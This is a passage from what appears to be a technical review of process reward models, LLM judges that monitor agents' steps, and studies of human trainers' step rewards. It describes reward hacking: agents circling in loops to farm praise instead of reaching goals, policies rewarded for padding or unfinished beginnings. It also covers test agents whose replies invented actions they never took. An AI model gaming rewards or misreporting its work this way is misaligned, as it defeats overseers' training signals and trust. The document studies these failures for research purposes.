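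The scores are also not exact forecasts. High prefix scores tended to be too low and low ones too high, as if the model used only part of the information it had. The score also often jumped at the token that ends the answer. Before that token, the answer could still gain a correct fact or a false one.

Nikulkov also tested a version trained on mathematics with only final-answer labels. Its average F1 score on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the earliest wrong step, was 44.9, compared with 78.3 for the best model trained on step labels.

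In a PPO experiment, one frozen model served as both reward model and value network. This cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and the resulting policy scored similarly. In a variant that added a small trainable component to the frozen model, a language-model judge preferred the new policy's answers 33.7% of the time and the ordinary policy's 34.3%. Both experiments used λ = 1, where prefix scores serve only as a baseline, so they don't show what would happen if those scores also decided which tokens get credit.

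A reward model that accurately forecasts the quality of the finished text will give a promising fragment a high score, which can cause a problem in training. Nath and colleagues saw this in their own reward model and note that a developer may want every incomplete text to score low, for example in creative writing. If training ended an attempt at the length limit and used the last prefix score as the reward, a policy could get a high reward for a good beginning with no ending.

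### Half-made images

Image generators of the diffusion type start from random noise and remove it over many steps, so their unfinished work is a noisy picture. An ordinary reward model needs a clean one. A common workaround is to have the generator predict the finished image in a single jump and score the prediction. If the noisy picture x_t is α_t times the clean image plus σ_t times the noise, and ε̂ is the generator's estimate of the noise, the predicted image is

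$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that this prediction is often inaccurate at early steps. This is because the formula multiplies any error in ε̂ by σ_t/α_t, which is 9 when the mixture is nine parts noise to one part image and about 0.1 when the proportions are reversed. When the prediction is wrong, the reward model may be judging a picture that the generator would never have produced.

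A reward model can instead score the noisy image directly. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) builds such a model from parts of a diffusion model, which already has to interpret noisy images to generate clean ones. Training a generator with it was 2.5 to 28 times faster than with earlier preference methods.

*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) measured how much the choice of noise level matters for a model of this kind. Combining the model's scores from several noise levels raised average agreement with human preferences from 71.5% to 72.5%, which suggests that different levels reveal slightly different things about an image. But an average over levels doesn't show how accurate the model is at the noisiest ones. *DRM* (2026), whose reward model can score any step of the process, points out that standard benchmarks don't measure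 this ability and that training for it may slightly reduce accuracy on clean images.

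## Measurements: judges marking reasoning steps and agents' actions

Process reward models (PRMs) usually learn from labels on individual steps rather than on finished answers. Their accuracy depends on the source of those labels, which is usually human markers or rollouts, and the two produce different kinds of errors.

### Human marks and rollout labels

Human marking is slow. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (*OSWorld-Pro*, 2026) needed more than 5,000 hours to label about 16,800 actions by agents that operate a desktop computer, or roughly 18 minutes per action. People also disagree when the question is open to interpretation. Two people marking independently almost always agreed on which part of the task an action was aimed at, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.99 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Their kappa was 0.87 on whether the action made progress. For example, an edit that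 adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug can reasonably be marked as progress or not.

Rollouts are a cheaper way to label reasoning steps. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* samples eight rollouts from each step, labels the step good if any of them reaches the correct answer, and gives an example of what can go wrong. In the example, the problem is to find the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly finds the factors 3 and 7 but treats the remaining 481 as prime. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the correct sum is 3 + 37 = 40, not 3 + 481 = 484.

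Suppose the model that writes the rollouts corrects the mistake and reaches 40 in 30% of its attempts. The chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, so the false step nearly always gets a good label. A PRM trained on such labels scored the step 88.9 out of 100, only slightly below the 90.1 it gave the valid step before it.

The opposite error is labeling a valid step as bad because the rollouts go wrong later. The same PRM gave only 40.3 to a correct conversion of a number from base 3.

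Both errors are common. On PRM800K, a large set of solutions in which people marked each step, rollout labels agreed with the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which model wrote the rollouts. More capable models did not reliably give better labels. A model with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66%. This is probably because capable models correct more of the mistakes in the steps they continue from.

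### Discounting rollouts that repair the step

In January 2026, the paper proposed a correction in which a second language model reads the successful rollouts. If a later line explicitly corrects the step under test, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. In the example, a rollout can reach 40 only by factoring 481, so the step's label changes to bad if the second model spots every repair. With a 7-billion-parameter model as the reader, agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 69%.

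This correction can't fix bad labels on valid steps, because a later failure isn't evidence for or against an earlier step. For those labels, the method trains a PRM on the corrected labels, replaces any label that differs too much from the PRM's prediction, and trains again, three times in all. This improved the results on a separate test, although retraining a model on its own predictions could entrench its mistakes.

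That test was ProcessBench, in which a judge must identify the earliest wrong step in a solution or say that there isn't one. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of how often the judge identifies the earliest wrong step in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one. A judge that accepts every solution therefore scores 0. The table compares three versions of the PRM from the paper with two other judges.

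| Judge | First error found, grade-school problems (%) | First error found, Omni-MATH olympiad problems (%) | Average F1, four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM trained on rollout labels | 33.2 | 12.9 | 30.4 |
| Repairs discounted | 55.6 | 20.8 | 44.3 |
| Repairs discounted, then retrained | 65.5 | 32.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 45.2 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 72.0 | 55.2 | 73.5 |

The accuracies used to calculate the 44.3 imply a score nearer 47, so the gain from the correction alone may be slightly larger. The first PRM passed 93% of the sound grade-school solutions but located only a third of the errors, as one would expect when repaired mistakes aren't labelled as errors. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B also learned from filtered rollout labels, but from about twelve times as many solutions.

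These scores are a poor guide to current general-purpose judges, because the version of GPT-4o in the table dates from August 2024. Newer models do very well at judging finished answers. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 with extended reasoning picked the better of two answers in 94.7% of 350 JudgeBench pairs, and GPT-5.6 did so in 93.1% with reasoning and 84.4% without it. But choosing between two complete answers is easier than finding the first wrong step in one, so these figures don't show how the newer models would score on ProcessBench.

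Nearly doubling the F1 score for error detection brought a smaller gain in the accuracy of finished solutions. When the PRMs chose among eight solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with the original labels to 75.9% with the full method. The model's single most likely solution was right 72.7% of the time, so choosing with the original PRM was worse than not choosing at all. The full method was about as accurate as a majority vote over the eight solutions, which scored 75.8% and needs no reward model.

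### What a label means after a model corrects itself

ProcessBench requires judges to find only the first error, so it doesn't address how to label the steps after it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (June 2026) treats an error as invalidating every later step. The January paper treats correctness as a property of the reasoning that should not depend on which model continues it. In practice, the two approaches agree as long as the mistake remains uncorrected. The January paper's final PRM also gave low scores to the lines that relied on the false claim that 481 is prime.

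They can disagree once the model repairs the mistake, as in the fractions problem, where the model corrects line two's wrong sign in line three. The table shows the labels under four rules, assuming that the model completes the solution correctly 70% of the time after line two and that the reader notices every repair.

| Line | Step judged alone | Whole prefix judged | Any of eight rollouts succeeds | Same, with repairs discounted |
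|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. General term | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| 2. Split with the wrong sign | Bad | Bad | Good | Bad |
| 3. Check that catches the sign | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| 4. Right answer | Good | Bad | Good | Good |

The whole-prefix label is useful for checking whether the text so far contains a false statement. Its drawback as a training signal is that line three gets the same mark as a line that carried the wrong sign forward, so a model would get no reward for catching its own mistake.

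Self-correction also causes trouble for the way *The Weakest Link Tells It All* trains its PRM, which uses only final answers as labels. The PRM predicts a probability p_t that each prefix contains an error, and training combines these into one prediction for the whole solution:

$$\hat p=\sum_t w_t\,p_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{p_t/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{p_j/\alpha}}$$

When α is small, the most suspicious prefixes get most of the weight. Taking only the highest p_t did not work, because the PRM then learned to judge only the complete solution and gave every earlier prefix a meaningless value.

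Training pushes the combined prediction towards 1 when the final answer is wrong and towards 0 when it is right. The fractions solution ends with the right answer, so training lowers the error probability of every prefix, including the three that are wrong by the paper's definition. The main analysis excludes self-correction, but according to a footnote, a simple conceptual transformation extends the method to reasoning that backtracks.

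Marking agents' actions raises the same question. The instructions for OSWorld-Pro count recovery as progress, including restoring an earlier state or running a check that reveals that the previous approach was wrong. By that rule, line three would count as progress.

### A step score with its own reliability

A PRM's score of 0.5 can mean that the attempt could go either way, or that the PRM has little idea how it will go. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (May 2026) tries to separate the two. Li and colleagues train a PRM to give two numbers for each step: the estimated chance of success μ, and a concentration κ that is high when the estimate is trustworthy. Together these define a beta distribution, a curve over all possible success rates from 0 to 1, with standard deviation

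$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

For a score of 0.7, σ is 0.26 if κ is 2 and 0.06 if κ is 50.

The training labels are counts, such as 11 successes in 16 rollouts. An ordinary PRM learns to predict the ratio 11/16 as if it were exact. This one learns to predict a distribution that makes the observed count likely, so its loss is small for a broad distribution when the evidence is ambiguous and large for a confident wrong prediction. An extra penalty, proportional to κ times the gap between μ and the observed ratio, discourages misplaced confidence.

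Li and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with images, using four base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used the PRM to choose among 16 solutions by average step score, minus a penalty for each step with a high σ. Averaged over four benchmarks, accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with an ordinary PRM. The PRM detected wrong steps about as well as an ordinary one, with F1 differences between −0.6 and +1.2 points.

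The system also used the reliability estimate to decide when to stop generating. It stopped once the best solution's cautious score exceeded every rival's optimistic score. Otherwise, it went back to a weak or uncertain step in a promising rival and wrote new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 solutions, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2 points.

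An ordinary PRM, with its uncertainty calculated from the score alone, had lower accuracy in every test. Both the scores and the uncertainty estimates differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from knowing which scores to trust.

The score still estimates value, so a false step that the model almost always repairs should get a high μ and a high κ. Li and colleagues used the scores to select and extend solutions and did not train a policy on them.

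### Agents: marking a run after it has ended

In training, an overseer can mark each step after the attempt is over. But a judge that guides a search or blocks a bad action has to decide before the later steps exist. A judge that is accurate with hindsight may be less accurate in this role, because later steps often reveal what an earlier one did.

OSWorld-Pro measures judges with hindsight. It has 305 tasks, such as building a spreadsheet and then using its chart in a presentation. Wang and colleagues divided the tasks into 2,814 subgoals that the agent has to complete in order. The agents' runs averaged 55 actions. For each action, human markers recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the action made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels.

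The judges were three OpenAI models from the GPT-5.6 family. Each received a whole run in a single request, with a screenshot for every action. The table shows results for the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting. The measure is macro-F1, which weights the "yes" and "no" labels equally, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common one.

| Question about each action | GPT-5.6 Sol | A second person |
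|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is it aimed at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is that subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the action make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The judge was nearly as good as a person at recognising completed subgoals but much worse at recognising progress. The true gap may be wider, because the progress score counts only actions for which the judge answered the feasibility question correctly. Hindsight probably helps most with completion, since an agent that moves on to the next subgoal has usually finished the last one. Wang and colleagues first tried asking about each action separately, but switched to one request per run because it needed far fewer calls. They give no accuracy figures for the earlier designs.

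The feasibility question, whether the subgoal could still be completed if the agent acted appropriately from then on, is the closest of the four to an estimate of value. People answered no for 15.3% of actions, but the judge did so for only 5.1%. Without reasoning, the same model answered no for 9.7%, so reasoning made it more optimistic. Park and colleagues also found PRMs too optimistic about reasoning problems. People found this question the hardest, and Wang and colleagues point out that a menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu.

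Even so, the marks are useful for measuring how far an agent got. The judge agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether the agent eventually completed a subgoal, compared with 95.6% for a second person. Marking all 305 runs cost about $250.

### Faults that leave the final reply unchanged

Some mistakes are visible only in the steps. A customer-service agent might refund the correct amount without first checking that the customer is eligible, then send the same reply as an agent that did check. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test around such cases. A scripted agent handled 100 simulated support requests without error, and a program then created 300 faulty runs, each by making one change to a correct run. The faults were of six kinds, with 50 runs each, and four of the kinds (200 runs) left the reply unchanged.

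The main judge was Qwen2.5, an open model with 14 billion parameters. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs in each of those four groups. It could not have detected the faults, because its input was identical to that of the clean run. It also flagged some good replies, including 13 of the 17 for clean full-price refunds. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty versions it flags. For these four groups the difference was zero.

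When the same model saw all the steps and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these runs and none of the 100 clean ones. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. The instructions also mattered. In a later experiment, the judge saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, and the difference in flag rates fell from 100 to 69 percentage points.

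The judge checked the agent's steps but still missed most of the invented statements in its replies. In another 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added one of four invented statements to its reply, such as that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. The judge caught one of the four in all 8 runs that included it, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 runs. A smaller judge, with 8 billion parameters, caught almost every fault by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

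Injected faults are also more clear-cut than real ones. Mohammadi let Qwen2.5 handle 60 requests itself, and a rule-based checker found faults in 13 of the runs, all because the agent stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of those 13, along with 4 of the 47 runs that the checker had passed. The 7 faulty runs it missed ended with replies that sounded as if the problem was solved. The perfect score on the 200 injected faults therefore shows that a judge needs to see the steps, but it doesn't predict how many real faults the judge would find.

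### Agents: judges that see only the past

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) tested judges under the conditions of live oversight. For each action, the judge saw the conversation so far, the available tools and the action itself, but no later steps and none of its own earlier verdicts. It had to explain any error it flagged. The agents worked on customer-service and data-analysis tasks. Three professional data scientists then checked 1,131 flags from 225 runs. On 15 runs that all three marked, their agreement was 0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

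| Judge | Flags | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

According to the paper's summary, the strongest judge scores about 88% for location and 65% for reasoning. The highest figures for any judge are slightly lower when all its flags are pooled, at 87% and 60%. More reasoning cut GPT-OSS-120B's false alarms from 187 to 68 and raised its fully correct flags from 157 to 250.

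These figures measure precision, or how often a flag is right. The human checkers did not search for errors that every judge had missed, so the share of errors the judges found is unknown. Qwen3 had the highest precision but produced only 148 fully correct flags, about 100 fewer than GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning.

Unlike the judges, the checkers could read the whole run. A suspicion that was reasonable at the time can look mistaken once the next step resolves it, so some of the false alarms may reflect missing information rather than poor judgement. The comparison with OSWorld-Pro is also indirect, because the two studies used different judges, tasks and measures. Neither study tested the same judge on the same action both with and without the later steps, so it is still unclear how much hindsight adds.

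Pisupati and colleagues also had a judge check each action of a customer-service agent during the work. The judge could ask for one retry. Over ten runs of 115 tasks per version, the agent completed slightly more tasks when the judge had seen 20 sample critiques that people had marked as fully correct. When the samples were mixed or faulty, the agent did not do significantly better than with a judge that had seen no samples.

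### Can this partial answer become a good one?

Researchers can also ask a judge directly how promising a partial answer is. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had a language model score partial answers to medical and scientific questions from 0 to 100 for their potential to become high-quality complete answers. The policy wrote several continuations at a time, and the search kept only the highest-scoring ones. A separate, stronger model graded the finished answers. The table shows average grades out of 100 with Qwen3-30B as the judge.

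| Policy and subject | No search | 4 continuations, keep 1 | 8, keep 2 | 20, keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, science | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, medicine | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, science | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

The search usually helped, and larger searches always did better than smaller ones. But for Llama-3.1-8B on science, it never beat writing a single answer, and the smallest search lowered the grade by more than nine points. The choice of judge also matters, since GPT-OSS-20B gave lower grades than Qwen3-30B in every setting. Part of the benefit may come not from foresight but from the judge having a list of criteria for a good answer, which the policy did not have.

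The same two judges were more reliable with finished work. The answer they chose from 4 to 40 complete ones beat a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 answers and 17.2 with 40. A search has to discard drafts early, so one bad choice can rule out every good ending.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how accurate the potential scores were, so we can't tell from their search results whether better forecasts produce better answers. For finished answers, they did compare the accuracy of judgements with training results. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, measured against the majority judgement of three stronger models. Policies trained on the ratings still scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins.

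The likely explanation is that ratings produce fewer ties, because training used GRPO, which gets no signal from a group of answers with equal rewards. In other comparisons, higher accuracy went with better results. Judging all the criteria in one request lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, and the policies trained that way did better in only six of 16 comparisons.

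## Studies of people: how human trainers reward work in progress

A person can judge a step correctly and still mislead the system in training, because the system may interpret the feedback differently from how the person meant it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which people trained simple agents by rewarding and punishing them as they worked.

### More praise than punishment

Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, reexamined the records of 46 people who had trained agents this way. Twenty-seven had trained an agent to play Tetris, and 19 had trained a simulated car to build up speed between two hills until it could reach the top of one. Forty-five of the 46 gave more reward than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the Tetris agents could not clear even ten lines per game, and their trainers still gave more reward than punishment,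 so good performance doesn't explain the imbalance.

This habit causes trouble when the task ends at a goal and the agent maximises its total reward. If rewards aren't discounted and some loop of steps earns more praise than punishment, the agent can increase its total without limit by repeating the loop. Reaching the goal ends the rewards at a finite total, so the agent does best by never finishing, however large the final reward is.

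Discounting makes the loop's total reward finite, but the total may still exceed the value of reaching the goal. A loop that earns an average of 0.5 per step is worth 0.5/(1 − γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. Each press of the reward key was worth 1, so trainers would have struggled to make the goal worth more than 50.

Knox and Stone fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of the 19 car trainers, then trained an agent on each model's scores over 4,000 attempts of up to 400 time steps. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, in which the car never reached the goal in the last 500 attempts. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of the models led to this result.

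The undiscounted agents drove well at first, for a period that varied between models, and then quickly stopped reaching the goal. The researchers watched five of them, and each was driving in a repeating circuit. With every model, the failing agent collected more predicted reward per attempt than an agent that considered only immediate reward, so the learning algorithm was working correctly.

These trainers had taught an agent that considered only immediate reward, and they may have adapted their feedback to it. So in a second study, 42 people recruited online each trained an agent in a small maze, and the agent used one of five discount factors from the start. Again, fewer agents succeeded as the discount factor rose. People with more far-sighted agents gave less reward relative to punishment, so they adapted to some extent. One of them reported that only the punishment key worked. Even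 so, 35 of the 42 reward models contained a positive reward cycle, including half of those from trainers who punished more than they rewarded.

### Two ways to stop the circling

The simplest remedy is for the agent to consider only the immediate reward. It then takes whichever step it expects the trainer to praise most, and has no incentive to repeat a loop of steps to accumulate more reward. (Some developers of modern systems have tried a related restriction, training on an overseer's immediate approval of each action.) The drawback is that the agent learns which steps the trainer likes but not what goal they serve. If an obstacle blocks the usual route, an agent that has learned the value of the goal can plan another, but an agent that considers only immediate reward needs new feedback.

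In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) tested a second remedy, treating the task as continuing. The agent starts again after reaching the goal, and the rewards it earns after restarting count towards the decision to finish. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for each step forward and nothing for each step back. Pacing back and forth earns an average of 0.5 per step, while going straight to the goal and starting again earns 1 per step, so finishing becomes the better plan.

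In their user studies, this change reduced the problem and sometimes removed it. It also produced the first agents to learn successfully from human reward alone while looking far ahead. But the problem returned when agents updated their value estimates mostly for states near their current position. Such an agent may discover a nearby loop long before it learns the value of starting again.

Potential-based shaping would also remove the loops, but it requires trainers to penalize every step back as much as they reward the step forward, and people rarely do.

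### Rewards as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two explanations for how people teach. Trainers might intend a reward as an incentive for the learner to maximize, or as a message that the step was correct. If they intend it as a message, a loop of actions that earns more praise than punishment does no harm, as long as the learner also interprets praise as a message.

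Their task used a grid of nine tiles. A virtual dog started in the bottom-left corner and had to reach a house in the top-right corner by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles were a garden it had to avoid. After each step, the trainer chose a response on a scale from −1 (a mild electric shock) to +1 (a few treats), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between.

| Experiment | People | Learner | Result |
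|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, one step each | 36 people created a positive reward cycle |
| 1b | 80 | Same, with two other feedback scales | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 did |
| 2a | 37 | One improving dog, two perfect days | A six-step loop still earned +0.67 on average |
| 2b | 41 | One improving dog, seven perfect days | The loop earned +0.19, not clearly above zero |
| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | Dogs or a child, learning from the feedback | People did not cut rewards that learners exploited |

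In the first experiment, the 24 dogs covered every possible move. The six-step loop goes up the path, one step along it, and back to the start through the garden. People's responses to those steps added up to +1.20 on average. People also recognised that a dog would accept some punishment for enough praise, with 35 of the 39 saying it would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Experiment 1b checked whether the mixed scale had caused the result. It made no difference whether the scale had only physical responses, such as a rub or a biscuit, or only verbal ones.

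Two patterns of feedback were common. Fifteen people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house, so a dog could earn rewards by pacing between two tiles. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier paper on some of the same data, found that only one of the 39 people gave feedback suited to a learner that maximises reward.

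People reduced their rewards as a dog improved. In the second experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule, whatever the trainer did, and then walked the six-step loop. After two perfect days, 24 of 37 people still gave the loop a net reward. After seven, the average net reward for the loop was close to zero, but people still praised correct steps along the path, so other loops could still have earned a net reward.

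The third set of experiments tested whether people would withdraw rewards once a learner exploited those rewards. Each study assigned its 180 people to one of six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward, and two treated feedback as evidence about which steps the trainer wanted. The learners were dogs that sometimes explored at random, dogs that didn't, and a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without crossing a white carpet. All six algorithms learned to stay on the path. The two that treated feedback as evidence usually went on to finish the task, but the reward maximisers often stayed on the path collecting praise.

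The instructions promised trainers a bonus that depended on the learner's performance, but trainers did not reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more when the learner exploited it than when it didn't. In the first of the three studies, they gave slightly more praise to the reward maximisers that could plan ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. Suitable feedback could have taught every learner, since simulated trainers succeeded with all six algorithms when they rewarded learners only for reaching the house and punished steps backwards or into the garden.

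The trainers in Knox and Stone's maze study, by contrast, shifted towards punishment when their agents were far-sighted. The two findings are compatible if people punish the extra bad steps but keep praising the good ones.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to signal that a step is correct, not as a quantity to maximise. The third set of experiments supports this most strongly, although some trainers may have meant their rewards as an incentive and failed to work out why it wasn't working. The conclusion also doesn't fully fit the 16 people who rewarded any step onto the path, since some of those steps were wrong for the task. Whether trainers mean rewards as signals or as incentives, a learner that maximises total reward will often learn the wrong behaviour.

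### Feedback that depends on the learner's level

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people reward the same step differently depending on the learner, so a reward doesn't only mean "correct step". Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden cells, and were told that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task. The dog behaved as described for two attempts. On the third, every dog took the same mediocre route, which avoided the forbidden cells but was longer than necessary. The table shows responses to the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50.

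| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step when it was an improvement and punish it when it wasn't. This resembles advantage, which compares a step with what the learner usually does. Suppose three possible steps lead to success with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The middle one has an advantage of about +0.3 for a learner that nearly always takes the worst step, and about −0.4 for one that nearly always takes the best. A step's advantage shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, which could explain why trainers praise less over time.

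People's feedback only partly resembles the advantage. When an alright dog repeats its usual route, the advantage is about zero, but people punished it at least as much as a good dog that had got worse. Ho's trainers also kept praising steps that a dog had taken perfectly for seven days. And exact advantages for a fixed policy cannot produce a positive reward cycle, because the gains and losses in value around a loop cancel. People probably judge both how an action compares with the learner's usual behaviour and whether it is correct.

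### What a learner should do with human feedback

The safest approach is to treat each response as a comment on the step just taken and not add it to a running total. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH that puts the trainer's feedback f where a policy update would normally have an estimated advantage:

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and α for the size of the update. Praise makes the step more likely and punishment makes it less likely. If the trainer doesn't respond, the policy stays the same. The full version also lets a response affect a few earlier steps, because people take a fraction of a second to react.

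One of the researchers used COACH to train a small wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, each in under two minutes. This shows that the method can work for an expert, but ordinary users might not succeed. TAMER, an older algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's feedback for each action, learned only three of the five. In one test, the trainer gave the robot many rapid rewards for standing still and later gave it a single reward for doing so again. The smaller reward lowered the feedback TAMER predicted for standing still, and the robot moved off.

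A similar problem could arise if a developer scored the individual steps of an early version of a model's work and reused those scores to train later versions. Praise for a mediocre step helps while the step is better than the model's usual work, but it holds the model back once the model can do better.

The learners that succeeded in Ho's third set of experiments used a different method. One version started with every way of assigning a move to each tile, 2,592 policies in all, and updated the probability that each was the trainer's target policy π*:

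$$P(\pi^{*}\mid h)\propto P(\pi^{*})\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^{*})$$

The history h contains all the steps so far and the feedback on them. Repeated praise makes this learner more confident that a step is right, but it doesn't make the step worth repeating for its own sake. A language model has too many possible policies to list, so a developer would have to approximate.

A learner may also not know which kind of feedback it is getting. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds: the task's own reward for the step, a mark of 1 for a correct step and 0 for any other, and advantage. It proves that a variant of COACH converges under all three if the trainer is perfectly consistent. This variant credits each step with all the feedback that follows it, so the learner can again gain reward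 by going in loops. The proof for correct-step marks assumes that they continue forever. If they stop at the goal, as in Ho's task, the four correct steps earn just under 4 at a discount factor of 0.99, while pacing back and forth on the path earns about 50.

### From virtual dogs to professional overseers

Most of these trainers were online workers giving feedback to cartoon learners in tasks with an obvious right answer, so a figure such as 36 out of 39 is a poor guide to how often professional annotators would create positive reward cycles. Knox and Stone also warn that different instructions might have changed their results. But expertise may not prevent these cycles. Ho and colleagues describe them as a common mistake even among people who understand reinforcement learning, and Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle is an example.

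The arithmetic behind the loops applies to any overseer. A text can't return to an earlier state, because every step makes it longer, but training on the total of mostly positive step scores can still reward padding, as it does when correct lines in a proof earn marks. Asking overseers to compare two candidates for the same step avoids part of the problem, because how generous they are overall doesn't affect the comparison.

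The experiments tested only how people express a judgement they already hold, because everyone who trained a dog in the games knew the right path. A professional overseeing unfinished research may not know which direction is right.

### Experts judging plans before anyone carries them out

A research proposal is unfinished work at its earliest stage. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well researchers agree about AI safety proposals, all written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, first alone, in about six minutes. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

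Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, researchers who had not discussed the proposals with each other agreed 49% of the time overall, but 68% of the time when the first researcher reported strong confidence, which happened in fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only judgements made with strong confidence, where the two scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time, mostly by comparing one person's score for one proposal with another person's score for the other. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe unusually clear cases,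 since agreement on proposals in general was close to chance.

The discussions showed why the experts disagreed. The most common reason, in 23% of cases, was that they had different factual expectations, such as whether a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. In another 21%, they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal, which more time might have prevented.

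People agreed much more about the computer agents' actions in OSWorld-Pro, but judging whether an agent can still complete a subgoal is a narrower task than judging whether a research plan is good.

The best model on TASTE, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, and every other model fell within that range. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to focus on that. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on the full set, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

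Agreement with experts also doesn't establish accuracy, because the benchmark doesn't include the results of carrying out the proposals. The experts could be wrong about which ones would succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers a weak test of experts' foresight. It compares research ideas from AI agents with papers released later. In a blinded study, experts judged AI proposals that matched no later paper to be less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that matched no AI proposal. Every human idea had led to a paper, so the experts favoured the ideas that people had managed to carry out. But a paper describes an idea in its final form, often after researchers have dropped whatever didn't work, and that alone could make it look more feasible than a proposal.

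## Training experiments: step feedback against final-answer feedback

### School maths and two kinds of error

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first thorough comparison of step feedback and final-answer feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error is the share of right answers whose solutions contain at least one wrong step. They estimated reasoning error by having people check 200 solutions with right answers from each system.

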